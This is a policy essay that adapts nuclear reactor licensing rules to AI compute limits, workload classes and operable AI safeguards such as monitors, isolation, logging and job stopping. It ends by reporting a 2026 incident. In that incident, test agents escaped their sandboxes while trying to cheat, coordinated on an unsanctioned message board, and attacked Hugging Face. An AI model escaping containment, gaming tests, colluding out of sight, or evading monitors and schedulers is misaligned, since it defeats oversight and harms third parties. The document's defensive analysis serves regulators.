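In a November 2025 draft international agreement, MIRI researchers proposed prohibiting training above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training, the further training after a model's main run, above 10²³ FLOP. Smaller runs of at least 10²² FLOP would be monitored. The draft would also require clusters with more computing power than 16 H100 chips to be kept in monitored facilities.

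The chip limit and the FLOP limit support each other. Sixteen chips running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and 40 percent utilization would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so a group that stays below the chip limit is very unlikely to exceed the FLOP limit by accident.

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, proposed much higher caps in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He would allow 10²⁷ FLOP for training and 10²⁰ FLOP/s for running a system. Capping training by total and operation by rate is sensible because a system may keep running indefinitely after its training ends.

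The table compares the proposals and the laws by how long the 100,000-chip cluster would take to reach each number at 40 percent utilization.

| FLOP | Source of the number | Time to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | MIRI draft, cap on post-training | 42 minutes |
| 10²⁴ | MIRI draft, cap on training | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ | EU threshold | 2.9 days |
| 10²⁶ | California and New York thresholds | 29 days |
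| 10²⁷ | Aguirre, cap on training | 289 days |

The two proposed training caps differ by a factor of 1,000. MIRI's would limit developers to roughly the compute Meta used in 2023 to train the largest Llama 2 model, about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, while Aguirre's would allow training runs above the thresholds in current law. The gap reflects different views of how much compute is dangerous, which measurement cannot settle. But the closer a cap is to the level thought dangerous, the more precise the measurement must be. A 30 percent error that matters little under a cap far below that level matters a great deal under one just below it.

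### A draft ceiling

The following text is hypothetical, and the bracketed numbers are placeholders. The compute limits report in the earlier draft could supply the first one.

> The training compute of any model shall not exceed [3 × 10²⁶] FLOP. Training compute is the sum of all integer and floating-point operations, at any precision, that any person has used at any site to set or change the model's weights, to generate training data for it, or to train any earlier model whose weights the model contains or started from. It excludes a run whose weights the developer has deleted and whose outputs the model does not use. The licensee shall keep a running count by an approved method and shall stop training before the count plus the method's uncertainty reaches the ceiling. A licensee without a valid record of utilization shall count every chip at its peak rate. No licensee shall train a model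 further without a record, or an approved estimate, of its earlier training compute.

The provision on uncertainty follows Peach Bottom. The better the measurement, the closer to the ceiling a developer may go:

| Method (uncertainties are illustrative) | Uncertainty | Training must stop at |
|---|---|---|
| Count of operations from checked job records | 2% | 2.9 × 10²⁶ |
| Chip-hours with measured utilization | 10% | 2.7 × 10²⁶ |
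| Chip-hours with assumed utilization | 30% | 2.3 × 10²⁶ |

If the utilization records fail altogether, the example cluster counts as running at 10²⁰ FLOP/s and would use up the ceiling in 35 days instead of 87. This rule would give developers a strong reason to keep the records in order, and the regulator would not have to prove the true utilization.

The draft has no allowance for brief excursions above the ceiling, and it doesn't need one because a running total has no fluctuations to average out. But a running total creates a problem that reactors don't have, because a developer who reaches the ceiling on a model can never train it again, even to fix a safety fault. The license could reserve a small part of the ceiling, perhaps [2] percent, for corrections that the regulator approves.

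#### A run split across two sites

Suppose a developer trains one model at two licensed facilities, each of which contributes 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The model exceeds the ceiling even though neither facility comes near it. The draft covers this case because it counts operations at any site. In practice, one licensee would have to be responsible for the combined count, and the two would have to exchange figures often. If each site runs 100,000 chips at 40 percent utilization, a week's delay in reporting could leave 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP uncounted, or 8 percent of the ceiling, while a day's delay would leave about 1 percent uncounted.

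Separate sites no longer need a fast connection to train a model together. In 2023 Google DeepMind researchers described DiLoCo, a training method in which groups of chips work on their own copies of a model and combine their changes only occasionally, with about 500 times less communication than usual. Under the draft, two such copies count as one model as soon as they are combined, even if a developer argues that they are two, because the result contains the weights of both.

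The uncertainty calculation must also account for whether the errors at different sites are independent. If the count at each of two sites is 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP with an independent error of 10 percent, the square-root rule from the reactor trip calculation gives an error of about 7 percent for the total. If both counts use the same utilization estimate from the developer, the errors are not independent and the error in the total stays at 10 percent.

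This case is harder when one of the sites is abroad and unlicensed. The licensed facility would then depend on the developer's statement of what happened there. A false statement would breach the license, but the facility could not detect it from its own meters.

#### A model trained in stages by different firms

Firm A trains a model with 2.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP and sells the weights to Firm B, which adds 0.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP of training. Firm C then adds another 0.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP of reinforcement learning. Training the finished model took 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total, but no firm used more than 2.0 × 10²⁶.

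Existing rules would treat this chain as a series of modest changes. Under the Commission's guidelines, a firm that modifies someone else's model normally becomes responsible for it as a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. B adds 30 percent to the training compute of the model it received and C adds 23 percent, both below the threshold. If each firm measures against the model it received, three firms that each stay just under a third could multiply the training compute by nearly 2.4 without any of them becoming a provider. California's definition of a frontier developer is based on the computing power the developer itself has used or intends to use, so B and C would probably fall outside it.

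These are reasonable results for a disclosure law, since a small firm should not inherit all of a large firm's duties. A ceiling, however, has to count the total compute used across all stages. Under the draft, Firm C receives a model with 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP already on its record and may add at most 0.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, minus the allowance for uncertainty.

The record is the weak point, because many developers publish weights without saying how much compute they used. A strict rule would stop licensees from adapting any of those models, so the draft accepts an approved estimate instead. An analyst could make one from the number of parameters and tokens if the developer has published both. Otherwise the regulator would have to assume a cautious value. A dishonest firm could also claim to have trained a purchased model from scratch, but its chip-hours would be far too low for that model, which is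 another reason to compare the two counts.

#### A distilled model

A developer trains a trillion-parameter model using 2.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP and has it write 10 trillion tokens of training data. The developer then trains a 100-billion-parameter model on that text. Writing the data takes 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and training the smaller model takes 6 × 10²⁴. Both count under the draft, for a total of 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 9 percent of the ceiling. California's wording does not clearly cover the compute used to write the data, which is more than three times the compute used to train the smaller model.

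Passing a small model trained on a larger one's outputs seems right as long as the larger one is legal, because a student model is seldom more capable than its teacher across the board. The small model should not pass if its teacher exceeded the ceiling, perhaps because a developer trained the teacher abroad or before the license existed. The license could forbid licensees to deliberately train a model on the outputs of one above the ceiling. Banning all training on such outputs would be unworkable, since AI-written text is now common on the public internet.

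Distillation also allows a slower form of evasion. A developer could train one model almost to the ceiling, use its outputs to train a second model with its own full compute allowance, and repeat. Every model would comply, but each would be trained on better data than the last. This resembles the alternating repairs that can keep a reactor outside a limiting condition for operation (LCO) indefinitely.

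Counting all of the teacher's training compute against the student would end this, but it would also prevent a developer who had reached the ceiling from using that model to make smaller and cheaper ones. A compromise would be to count a share of the teacher's compute equal to the share of the student's training tokens that the teacher generated. If the large model above generated 30 percent of the tokens, the student would start at 0.87 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This rule is easy to calculate, but the share is arbitrary, because a few billion well-chosen tokens may pass on more of the teacher's ability than trillions of ordinary ones.

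## Limiting which workloads a facility may run

Besides capping the compute a training job may use, a license could limit the kinds of jobs a facility runs, for example by letting it serve users but not train models. Reactor technical specifications sort a plant's operating states into modes and apply different rules to each, though they don't list permitted jobs.

### The six reactor modes

The NRC template for Westinghouse plants defines the modes by four properties:

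| Mode | Name | Reactivity (*k*) | Power | Coolant temperature | Vessel-head bolts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Power operation | 0.99 or more | Above 5% | Any | |
| 2 | Startup | 0.99 or more | 5% or less | Any | |
| 3 | Hot standby | Below 0.99 | | 350°F or more | |
| 4 | Hot shutdown | Below 0.99 | | Between 200°F and 350°F | All fully tensioned |
| 5 | Cold shutdown | Below 0.99 | | 200°F or less | All fully tensioned |
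| 6 | Refueling | | | | One or more not fully tensioned |

Here *k* is the number of neutrons in one generation of the chain reaction divided by the number in the previous one. At *k* = 1 the reaction sustains itself. Because the boundary is at 0.99, a plant starting up has to meet the Mode 2 requirements slightly before *k* reaches 1.

The temperatures are placeholders for each plant's own values, but the table defines the modes precisely. A shut-down reactor at exactly 350°F is in Mode 3, and one at exactly 200°F is in Mode 5. Power is a percentage of rated thermal power, and a footnote excludes decay heat, which the fuel still gives off after fission stops. Loosening even one of the bolts that hold down the reactor vessel's lid puts the plant in Mode 6.

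Each LCO names the modes in which it applies. The control rods have to be operable and aligned only in Modes 1 and 2, since they are normally fully inserted in the others. Drafters can also split a mode. The LCO on shutdown margin applies in Modes 3 to 5 and in the part of Mode 2 where *k* is below 1. The loops that carry coolant between the core and the steam generators have two LCOs for Mode 5, one for when the loops are full of water and one for when they are not.

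Modes also determine how far an operator has to shut the reactor down after breaching a limit. LCO 3.1.3 sets an upper and a lower limit on how the core's reactivity responds to water temperature. The upper limit applies only while *k* is at least 1, so an operator who can't correct a breach has to bring *k* below 1. The lower limit applies in Modes 1 to 3, so an operator who breaches it has to go to Mode 4.

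### Moving from one mode to another

LCO 3.0.4, the rule that stops a cold plant from heating up with a broken diesel generator, allows a plant to enter a mode with an LCO unmet in three situations:

- The required actions would let the plant stay in the new mode indefinitely. For example, a plant may keep running with a faulty containment valve once the crew has closed off the pipe it serves.
- The operator has assessed the risk, found the change acceptable and taken any precautions needed. Some LCOs rule this out.
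- An individual specification allows it.

The rule also never blocks a change of mode that is part of a shutdown or is needed to carry out the required actions. Without this exception, a plant could not lawfully enter cold shutdown if equipment needed only in that mode were faulty. A companion rule, SR 3.0.4, requires the tests for a mode to be up to date before the plant enters it.

These rules make starting harder than continuing, which would suit AI training because a developer loses little by starting a run a day late but may lose a good deal by interrupting one. If the system that logs training jobs failed, a license could forbid new runs immediately but let existing runs continue for a short time during the repair.

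The second exception would not transfer well to compute licenses. Reactor operators can often base the assessment on a numerical model of accident risk, and AI developers have nothing comparable. A compute license could leave out the exception or require the regulator's agreement each time it is used.

The template also has test exceptions, which let a plant set aside named requirements during special tests. One covers physics tests in Mode 2, when power is at most 5 percent. All other requirements continue to apply. An AI developer might need a similar exception to study a model with its refusal training removed. The license could permit that on a small, isolated cluster and keep all other rules in force.

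### A draft table of workload classes

A reactor is in one mode at a time, but a data center runs many jobs at once, so a compute license would have to assign a class to each job rather than to the whole facility. The table below is hypothetical, and its bracketed numbers are placeholders.

| Class | Workload | Draft boundary | Where the boundary is weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Idle | Power within [10]% of the chips' idle level | Very small jobs fit inside the margin |
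| 1 | Serving a released model | Weights match a registered fingerprint and do not change | The match does not show what the outputs are for |
| 2 | Internal use of an unreleased model | Weights match no registered fingerprint and do not change | No hardware measurement separates it from Class 1 |
| 3 | Fine-tuning and small experiments | Weights change; under [10²⁴] FLOP | Small jobs can add up to a large one |
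| 4 | Large-scale reinforcement learning | Weights change; [10²⁴] FLOP or more, at least [half] of it spent generating training data | Most of the work looks like serving |
| 5 | Pre-training and other large training | Weights change; [10²⁴] FLOP or more; not Class 4 | A customer can disguise or split the job |

Only the size limits resemble the reactor table, because they are numbers that an operator can calculate from records. Workloads in Classes 1 and 2 involve the same computing and differ in whether the developer has released the model, which is a fact about the business. A fingerprint, or cryptographic hash, can establish whether a set of weights is on a register of released models, but it changes completely if a single weight changes, so a developer would have to register every compressed or updated version separately. The license would also have to define "released". GPT-5.6 was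 arguably between released and unreleased when OpenAI first offered it only to a small group of partners.

The binding text might read:

> The licensee shall assign every AI job of more than [10²³] FLOP to a class before starting it. Jobs that change the same weights count as one job. A job that generates training data and the training that uses that data count as one job. A job that fits two classes belongs to the higher-numbered class, and a job that the licensee cannot classify belongs to Class 5. No job may start in a class, or move into one, unless the license authorizes that class and the facility meets the conditions for it. The licensee may always stop a job and save its weights.

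The last sentence is the counterpart of the shutdown exception, but narrower. A reactor that moves from Mode 1 to Mode 5 gets safer at nearly every step, while the order of the AI classes is a poor guide to danger. A developer who stops a pre-training run and lets employees use the saved model has moved from Class 5 to Class 2, and that use may well be more dangerous than the training run. So the AI exception covers stopping the run and saving the model, but not using the saved model.

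#### Twenty percent of what?

Senator Warner's data-center tax bill, with its undefined test of whether at least 20 percent of a facility is used for AI, lacks the precision of the reactor table. Consider an invented data center with ten halls of equal size, one of them full of AI accelerators:

| Measure | AI hall | Other nine halls | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor space | 1 hall | 9 halls | 10% |
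| Power | 12 megawatts | 18 megawatts | 40% |
| Servers | 1,100 | 36,000 | 3% |

The facility is covered if the test is based on power, but exempt if it is based on floor space or servers. If the other halls run an online shop that uses AI to recommend products, some of their work might count too. A drafter could remove most of this ambiguity by naming the quantity, the equipment and the period, for example "at least 20 percent of the electricity delivered to computing equipment in a calendar quarter goes to AI accelerators". That wording would still count accelerators running weather simulations, but an inspector could measure the share with a meter.

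### Telling the classes apart from outside the job

A cloud provider normally can't inspect a customer's code or data, so it has to infer the kind of workload from other signs. Heim and colleagues divide AI work into design, training, enhancement (such as fine-tuning) and deployment, and list the data that providers could use to tell them apart. The table below combines their findings with basic facts about how the hardware behaves.

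| Signal | What it can indicate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Job size and duration | Whether a large training run was possible at all | The same chips could have been serving users |
| Power draw | Training keeps chips steadily busy; serving rises and falls with demand | A customer can run filler work |
| Network traffic | Training involves heavy, regular traffic between chips and little with the internet | Some training methods communicate rarely |
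| Chip counters | Generating text often strains a chip's memory more than its arithmetic units | Not every provider collects them |
| Customer declarations | The purpose of the job | The customer may lie |

Job size and duration are the hardest data for customers to falsify, because they come from the provider's own billing records. Customers can alter their power and network patterns, but doing so would probably reduce performance. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024 and learned that providers often already collect this kind of technical data to improve their services.

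The table simplifies power draw, which stays fairly steady over hours of training but can swing within seconds because thousands of chips may pause and resume together. Meta reported swings of tens of megawatts while training Llama 3.1. These swings are a useful sign of a large training run. However, they also strain the electricity grid, so engineers are working to smooth them out, and the sign may fade even if nobody is trying to hide anything.

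The main experiment that Heim and colleagues cite used data from more than 3,000 jobs run on AI accelerators in MIT's Supercloud computing cluster. Classifiers trained on measurements from individual machines identified with 95 percent accuracy which of ten model architectures a job used. Other researchers sorted scientific computing jobs with similar accuracy, some using only power draw.

This is decent evidence that different jobs leave recognizable traces, but recognizing an architecture is a different task from distinguishing training and serving. The researchers also ran most of the jobs themselves, with more uniform software and fewer hardware setups than a commercial cloud, and nobody was trying to fool the classifier. The experiments date from 2017 to 2022, before reinforcement learning became a major part of training large models.

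Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5 percent error rate may be too high if each error triggers a report to a regulator. Suppose a provider runs 1,000 large jobs in a month, of which 10 violate the license. A classifier that catches 95 percent of violations and wrongly flags 5 percent of lawful jobs would flag 9 or 10 violations and about 50 lawful jobs, so roughly five of every six flags would be false. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 percent for half the flags to be correct.

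They therefore propose using a classifier only as one step in a longer process. The provider first lists the few hardware setups it offers that could train a frontier model efficiently, then collects labeled data on how different jobs behave on each. When a customer requests one of these setups, the provider verifies their identity and has them declare what the job is for. The classifier checks the declaration against the machine data, and staff follow up when the result is uncertain.

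If classification fails completely, the provider still knows the customer's total compute use, and no single job can have used more than that. An operator could then treat that total as one Class 5 job, much as the draft ceiling counts every chip at its peak rate when utilization records are missing.

A license could also limit the hardware, which would avoid the need to classify workloads. Section 50.36 has a category for design features, and a facility licensed only for serving could have slow connections between groups of [256] chips. That would make ordinary pre-training very inefficient, but it would not prevent training methods that communicate rarely, such as DiLoCo, and it would barely hinder the text-generating part of reinforcement learning.

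### Reinforcement learning looks mostly like serving

A model generates its attempts at a task during reinforcement learning through the same operation it uses to answer a user. In 2024, Heim and colleagues classed reinforcement learning as enhancement, which they described as refining a trained model on a smaller dataset, but that description no longer fits the largest reinforcement learning runs.

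If the model produces *g* tokens for each one it learns from, the costs given earlier (2 FLOP per parameter to produce a token and 6 to learn from one) give

share of compute spent generating = 2*g* / (2*g* + 6)

With *g* = 10, generation accounts for 77 percent of the computation. Its share of chip time is higher because chips run less efficiently while generating text than while learning. If utilization is 10 percent during generation and 40 percent during learning, generation takes about 93 percent of the chip-hours. An inspector who checked a random chip at a random moment would then find it generating text more than nine times in ten, just as a chip serving users does.

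Two signs of reinforcement learning remain. The first is a cluster that generates a lot of text but sends little of it out, since reinforcement learning needs no outside users. A company's internal use of a model can look the same, however. The second is frequent weight transfers, since the chips generating text need new weights whenever the model improves. For a model with a trillion parameters stored as 16-bit numbers, each full update is 2 terabytes. A serving cluster has to load new weights only when the developer changes the model, while a reinforcement learning cluster may do so many times a day. A developer can shrink these transfers by training only a small set of additional weights and sending those.

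The line between serving and training disappears when a developer trains a model on live users' responses. Cursor, a company that makes coding software, described in 2025 how it trained its autocomplete model on whether users accepted the suggestions and released new versions several times a day. Under the draft text, serving and training would count as a single job because serving produces the data for training. The combined job would be in Class 4 if it reached 10²⁴ FLOP and spent at least half of that compute generating data.

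The two parts can also be in different places. In 2025 the startup Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter model with text generated on contributors' machines around the world. A facility licensed only for serving could contribute to a training run in the same way, and this would be hard to detect from its outgoing traffic, since 10 billion tokens of text are only about 40 gigabytes. The draft forbids this, but the operator would have to rely on the customer to declare it.

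### Three hard cases

#### Serving by day, training by night

Suppose a company has 20,000 accelerators that serve users for 16 hours a day and train a new model for the other 8. At 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per chip, each night of training uses 2.3 × 10²³ FLOP. If each night counted as a new job under the license, the company would stay in Class 3, even though a year of training would total 8.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Under the draft, all the nights count as one job because they change the same weights. The run passes 10²⁴ FLOP on the fifth night. A developer can predict this from the start, so the license should require the higher class from the first night.

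The cluster also changes class twice a day, while a reactor may go more than a year between refuelings. Any tests required before training begins would have to be automatic and quick. A ten-minute test each evening would take 0.7 percent of the cluster's time, which seems tolerable. But many operators reassign chips minute by minute as demand changes, so the cluster may not switch over at a single moment. It is easier to run the test when a job starts or first exceeds a set number of chips.

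If the company served each morning's version of the new model to its own staff, that use would fall in Class 2, and the company would need authorization for that class as well.

#### A cloud with many customers

Most customers of a large cloud use too few accelerators to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days. An accelerator running at 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s completes about 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP in that time, so a customer would need more than 320 of them. The provider could ignore smaller accounts for this purpose if it could detect when several belonged to the same customer.

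Heim and colleagues compare the risk of a customer splitting one job across several accounts to "structuring" in banking, where a criminal splits a large payment to stay below the reporting threshold. Ten accounts with 100 accelerators each could together deliver 3.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days. Traffic between the accounts' machines would suggest that the machines were working on one job. If the accounts were with different providers, only a regulator receiving records from all of them could find the pattern.

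The required action also has to be narrow. If one customer breaks the rules, the provider should suspend that customer's job and leave the others running. A fault in something all customers share, such as the logging system, would affect every job in the classes that depend on it.

#### Agents that start training jobs

A developer declares a Class 2 job in which an unreleased model works as a research agent. The agent then starts training other models. The declaration was true when the developer made it, but it no longer describes what the chips are doing.

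The simplest control is the scheduler, the software that assigns chips to jobs. The license could require the scheduler to reject any training job from an agent unless a named person had authorized that class and amount of compute. The agent must not be able to change the scheduler, for the same reason that a reactor's trip circuits are isolated from its control circuits. This control would miss training on chips already assigned to the agent, because an agent able to run its own code there could update weights without submitting a new job. Chip counters might reveal such training, but there is little evidence that they would.

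Many small experiments are a harder case. If an agent runs 300 of them at 5 × 10²¹ FLOP each, the total is 1.5 × 10²⁴, but because they train unrelated models, the draft puts each one below the reporting size. That may be acceptable, since human researchers work the same way. A cautious regulator could set a separate limit on the total compute an agent may use for training before a person reviews the results.

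### Existing rules on who may use computing power

US export controls are the closest existing law to a limit on workloads, although they mostly restrict customers. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them.

In January 2025 BIS issued the AI diffusion rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips that included two authorizations for data-center operators. A "universal" authorization would have let a trusted company build in most countries, as long as it kept at least 75 percent of its AI computing power in the United States and close allies and no more than 7 percent in any other single country. A "national" authorization covered one country and came with a quota of chips. These conditions dealt much more with where the chips were and how well the operator protected them than with what the chips were used for.

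The rule came closer to limiting workloads by requiring a license to export the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. According to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025), cloud providers that trained such a model for a foreign customer risked aiding a violation if the customer then exported the weights, so they were to ask whether the customer intended to export them. Heim and colleagues recommend this kind of customer declaration.

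The rule's requirements produced no practical experience. Most compliance dates were in May 2025, and some baseline security duties for authorized data centers were not due until January 15, 2026, according to the legal site JD Supra (2025). BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

In the meantime BIS used narrower conditions. Under a January 2026 chip-export rule in the Federal Register, the recipient must screen its customers to prevent unauthorized remote access. The applicant must also list remote users that are located, or have a parent company headquartered, in China, Russia or six other places.

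#### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Export controls long had a gap for cloud computing. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that BIS advised in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips abroad that it could not lawfully import. When BIS (2026) announced a new rule in November 2026, it said it aimed to stop companies from getting around the controls this way.

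The rule took effect on November 19. It requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the center will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo, or to their subsidiaries. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Total processing performance, the export-control measure described earlier, is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s.

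At 40 percent utilization, 760 H100s would complete about 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, just under the European Union's 10²⁵ threshold. A customer below the limit could not train a frontier model from scratch in any useful time, but could fine-tune one or run one for many users. This capacity limit restricts the largest training jobs without requiring anyone to classify them.

Three parts of the rule would be useful in a compute license. First, the threshold applies across "linked data centers", meaning facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, so an operator cannot avoid it by spreading a customer over several buildings. Second, a data center that bought its chips for other customers needs a license when it begins serving a covered company above the threshold. This resembles LCO 3.0.4, since the duty arises when the facility enters the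 new state. Third, data centers that were already providing such services have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license.

The third is an exemption based on workload. The license requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", which online retailers and social media companies, for example, use to choose what to show people. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) explains that these do not pose the same threat to national security. The distinction is reasonable in principle, but a job's purpose is the hardest thing for a data center operator to observe. Some newer recommender systems use the same architecture as language models, so their training may produce similar power and network patterns. A provider using the exemption will probably have to rely on contracts and declarations, and a customer approved for a recommender could later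 use the same chips for something else.

Morrison Foerster suggests that operators of several sites consider separating the computing that serves covered companies from the rest. An AI regulator might prefer the same approach, because a separate cluster with its own network and power meter is much easier to monitor than part of a shared one.

### Privacy and trade secrets

AI developers have good reasons to object to workload monitoring. The size and timing of a training run can reveal when a company will release its next model. A classifier that can identify a model's architecture from machine data, like the one in the MIT experiment, can reveal a trade secret. Several of the largest cloud providers also develop AI models, so the company collecting the data may be a competitor. Smaller customers may object that the provider is monitoring them on the government's behalf.

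Heim and colleagues reply that providers already hold much of this data for billing and maintenance, and that a size threshold would exempt nearly all customers. They reject giving providers direct access to code and data, and they want the terms of service to state clearly what data the provider collects, how it stores the data and how it may use it. This answers the small customer's objection better than the large developer's, because the large developer would still be monitored.

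Reactor licensing offers another partial answer. Fuel and equipment vendors give the NRC proprietary methods and data, and can ask it to withhold them from the public. The NRC reviews the full document and publishes a version with the sensitive parts removed. An AI regulator could receive job records directly from the developer, while the provider would see only a total and a class. The regulator would then hold secrets that are very attractive to thieves, so it would need strong security.

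Confidential computing could reduce how much anyone has to disclose. Some processors and AI chips, including the H100, can run a job in a protected area that the data center's owner cannot read. The chip can issue a signed statement about the job, which the customer passes to the provider or the regulator. In principle, a customer could prove that a set of weights was on the public register and had not changed, without revealing anything else. Heim and colleagues cautioned that nobody had fully validated these techniques in production, and that one proposed method for verifying training data still required the customer to share sensitive data with the verifier.

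The two approaches also conflict. The H100 turns off its performance counters in its standard confidential mode because they could leak information about the job. A customer who uses that mode for legitimate privacy reasons removes one of the signals a classifier needs. A license could accept this if the customer supplied the signed statement instead, and treat a large job with neither counters nor a statement as Class 5.

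## Requiring safeguards to be in working order

Most LCOs cover equipment that stands idle until something goes wrong. A diesel generator may run for only an hour or two a month, but it has to be ready at any moment. Many AI safeguards, such as a mechanism for stopping jobs, are also needed only occasionally. A license could require such safeguards to be operable without settling how much compute is dangerous or what a customer's job is for, so this may be the part of the reactor template that suits AI best. The hard part is defining "operable" for a safeguard that monitors a computer program.

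### How operators judge equipment

Equipment is operable only if it can perform its specified safety function, which is what the plant's licensing documents require it to do in an accident. Losing the ability to do some other job does not make a pump inoperable.

The support systems a safeguard needs, such as cooling, must also work, whether or not the specifications mention them. These needs can change with the weather. According to the NRC's *Operability Determinations* (2019), a guide for inspectors that the NRC still listed as current in 2026, a pump room may need ventilation only in summer, and a pipe may need electric heating only in winter. The plant should review its judgments about which support systems are needed from time to time.

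Once the senior licensed operator on shift declares equipment operable, staff may presume it stays operable until contrary evidence appears. When somebody finds a problem, the operator considers whether it substantively affects the safety function. If it does not, the plant handles it through its ordinary repair program. If it does, the operator must promptly decide, based on analysis, partial tests, experience or engineering judgment, whether there is still "reasonable assurance" that the equipment would work. Reasonable assurance requires "a high degree of confidence" but not certainty. If equipment has plainly failed, the operator skips this assessment and declares it inoperable.

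Equipment is always classed as either operable or inoperable. Suppose a test shows that a generator's bearing is running hot, but the operator still judges the generator operable. An inspector who disagrees needs technical evidence that the operator did not consider, such as a rising trend in earlier readings or a lower temperature limit in the manufacturer's manual.

Operators may not consider the probability of an accident when deciding whether equipment is operable. Equipment is operable only if it could do its job in an accident, so a plant cannot call a broken generator operable just because the grid is unlikely to fail this week. The same rule for AI would stop a developer from excusing a broken monitor on the grounds that the model is probably well behaved.

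Operators must also consider damage that the accident itself would cause. In the NRC's example, a broken pipe whips around and disables a pump, so analysts can't count on that pump to respond to the break. A log that a misbehaving model can edit has the same defect.

During a repair, staff may take temporary measures such as extra readings. A person may sometimes stand in for an automatic device, but only with written procedures, training, and enough time to notice the signal and reach the controls. Where an automatic device protects a safety limit, the NRC does not accept a person as a substitute.

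### Redundant trains and what tests prove

With redundant trains, a plant can still perform a safety function after any single failure. While one of two trains is out for repair, the plant has no protection against a further failure, so the repair has a deadline. Several failures that result from one occurrence count as a single failure, so two pumps that depend on one power cable are not truly redundant, however reliable each pump is.

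The NRC template defines several kinds of test that would be useful for AI safeguards. The right-hand column is hypothetical.

| Test | What reactor staff do | Possible AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Channel check | Compare an instrument's reading with independent readings of the same quantity | Compare the number of actions a monitor reviewed with the number the servers recorded |
| Channel operational test | Inject a signal as close to the sensor as practicable | Plant a known violation where the model's output enters the monitor |
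| Response time test | Measure the time from crossing a limit until the safety equipment can do its job | Measure the time from a violation until the job stops |
| Staggered testing | Test one of *n* trains in each interval, and all of them over *n* intervals | Test each monitor on a different day |

Some tests take the equipment out of service while they run, and the operator must then declare it inoperable. The NRC accepts this because most tests are short and the added confidence outweighs the brief loss of protection. Staff may not keep repeating a failed test until it passes. If a reading looks wrong and nobody can explain it, they must attribute it to the pump they are testing rather than the gauge.

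A missed test does not immediately make equipment inoperable, because the grace period described earlier gives the plant time to perform it. Plants that have adopted an industry change called TSTF-529 may in some circumstances use the grace period even for a test that nobody has ever performed. A compute license should not allow this, because an untested AI safeguard has nothing to support a presumption that it works, whereas a reactor pump of a common design has decades of performance data.

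### Five candidate safeguards

A compute license could begin with the five safeguards below. The table is hypothetical, and the bracketed numbers are placeholders.

| Safeguard | Specified function | Pass-or-fail test | Performance number | Independent backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of model activity | Detect a model acting outside its task and alert a person who can stop it | Plant violations and see whether the alerts arrive | Reviews [99.9]% of actions; catches [95]% of test violations | A second monitor that uses different data and a different model |
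| Protection of model weights | Prevent unauthorized copying | A hired team tries to remove a dummy file | At most [20] gigabytes a day leave the storage network | Encryption, with the keys held elsewhere |
| Network isolation of test environments | Keep a model under test away from the internet and other internal systems | Try to connect out from inside | [0] successful connections | A second firewall with a different administrator |
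| Logging | Keep a complete record that no model can alter | Compare the log with a separate count; try to change an entry | [99.99]% of jobs recorded; [0] changes | A copy on storage that nobody can overwrite |
| Ability to stop jobs | Halt every copy of a job and keep it halted | Stop a real job without warning | All copies halted within [10] minutes | Cutting off network or power |

The ability to stop jobs is the most like a pump, because staff can test it by ordering a stop and timing it. Isolation is nearly as easy to test, but a test shows only that the routes staff tried are closed.

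Weight protection is the hardest safeguard to quantify, since a successful thief may leave no trace. A limit on outgoing data gives a partial measure, and Anthropic announced such controls in May 2025. If the limit were 20 gigabytes a day, a thief would need 100 days to copy the 2 terabytes of a trillion-parameter model over the network. Compressing the weights would shorten that time, and the limit would not stop an employee from carrying out a disk.

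### What developers and the EU code require

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI contains a few terms that an inspector could check. Developers who sign it must state which kinds of attackers their security should withstand. They must audit access to unreleased weights at least every six months, arrange outside security reviews, and report a serious security breach, including the theft of weights, within five days. But the code sets no minimum detection rate for monitors and has no equivalent of an action table for when a monitor breaks down.

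Developers' own frameworks are mostly looser than an LCO, and typically match levels of capability to levels of protection. Google DeepMind's framework recommends a security level for each dangerous capability, using a scale from the research organization RAND that grades protections by the attackers they can stop. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses whether safeguards are adequate and makes recommendations to the company's leadership. These are judgments about whether a safeguard's design is good enough, while an LCO covers whether the safeguard is working today and what happens if it is not.

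### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities in sandboxes, closed environments that should have kept them off the internet. Agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while looking for ways to cheat on the test. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), from the evaluation group METR and Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at OpenAI preparing their *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had attacked Hugging Face.

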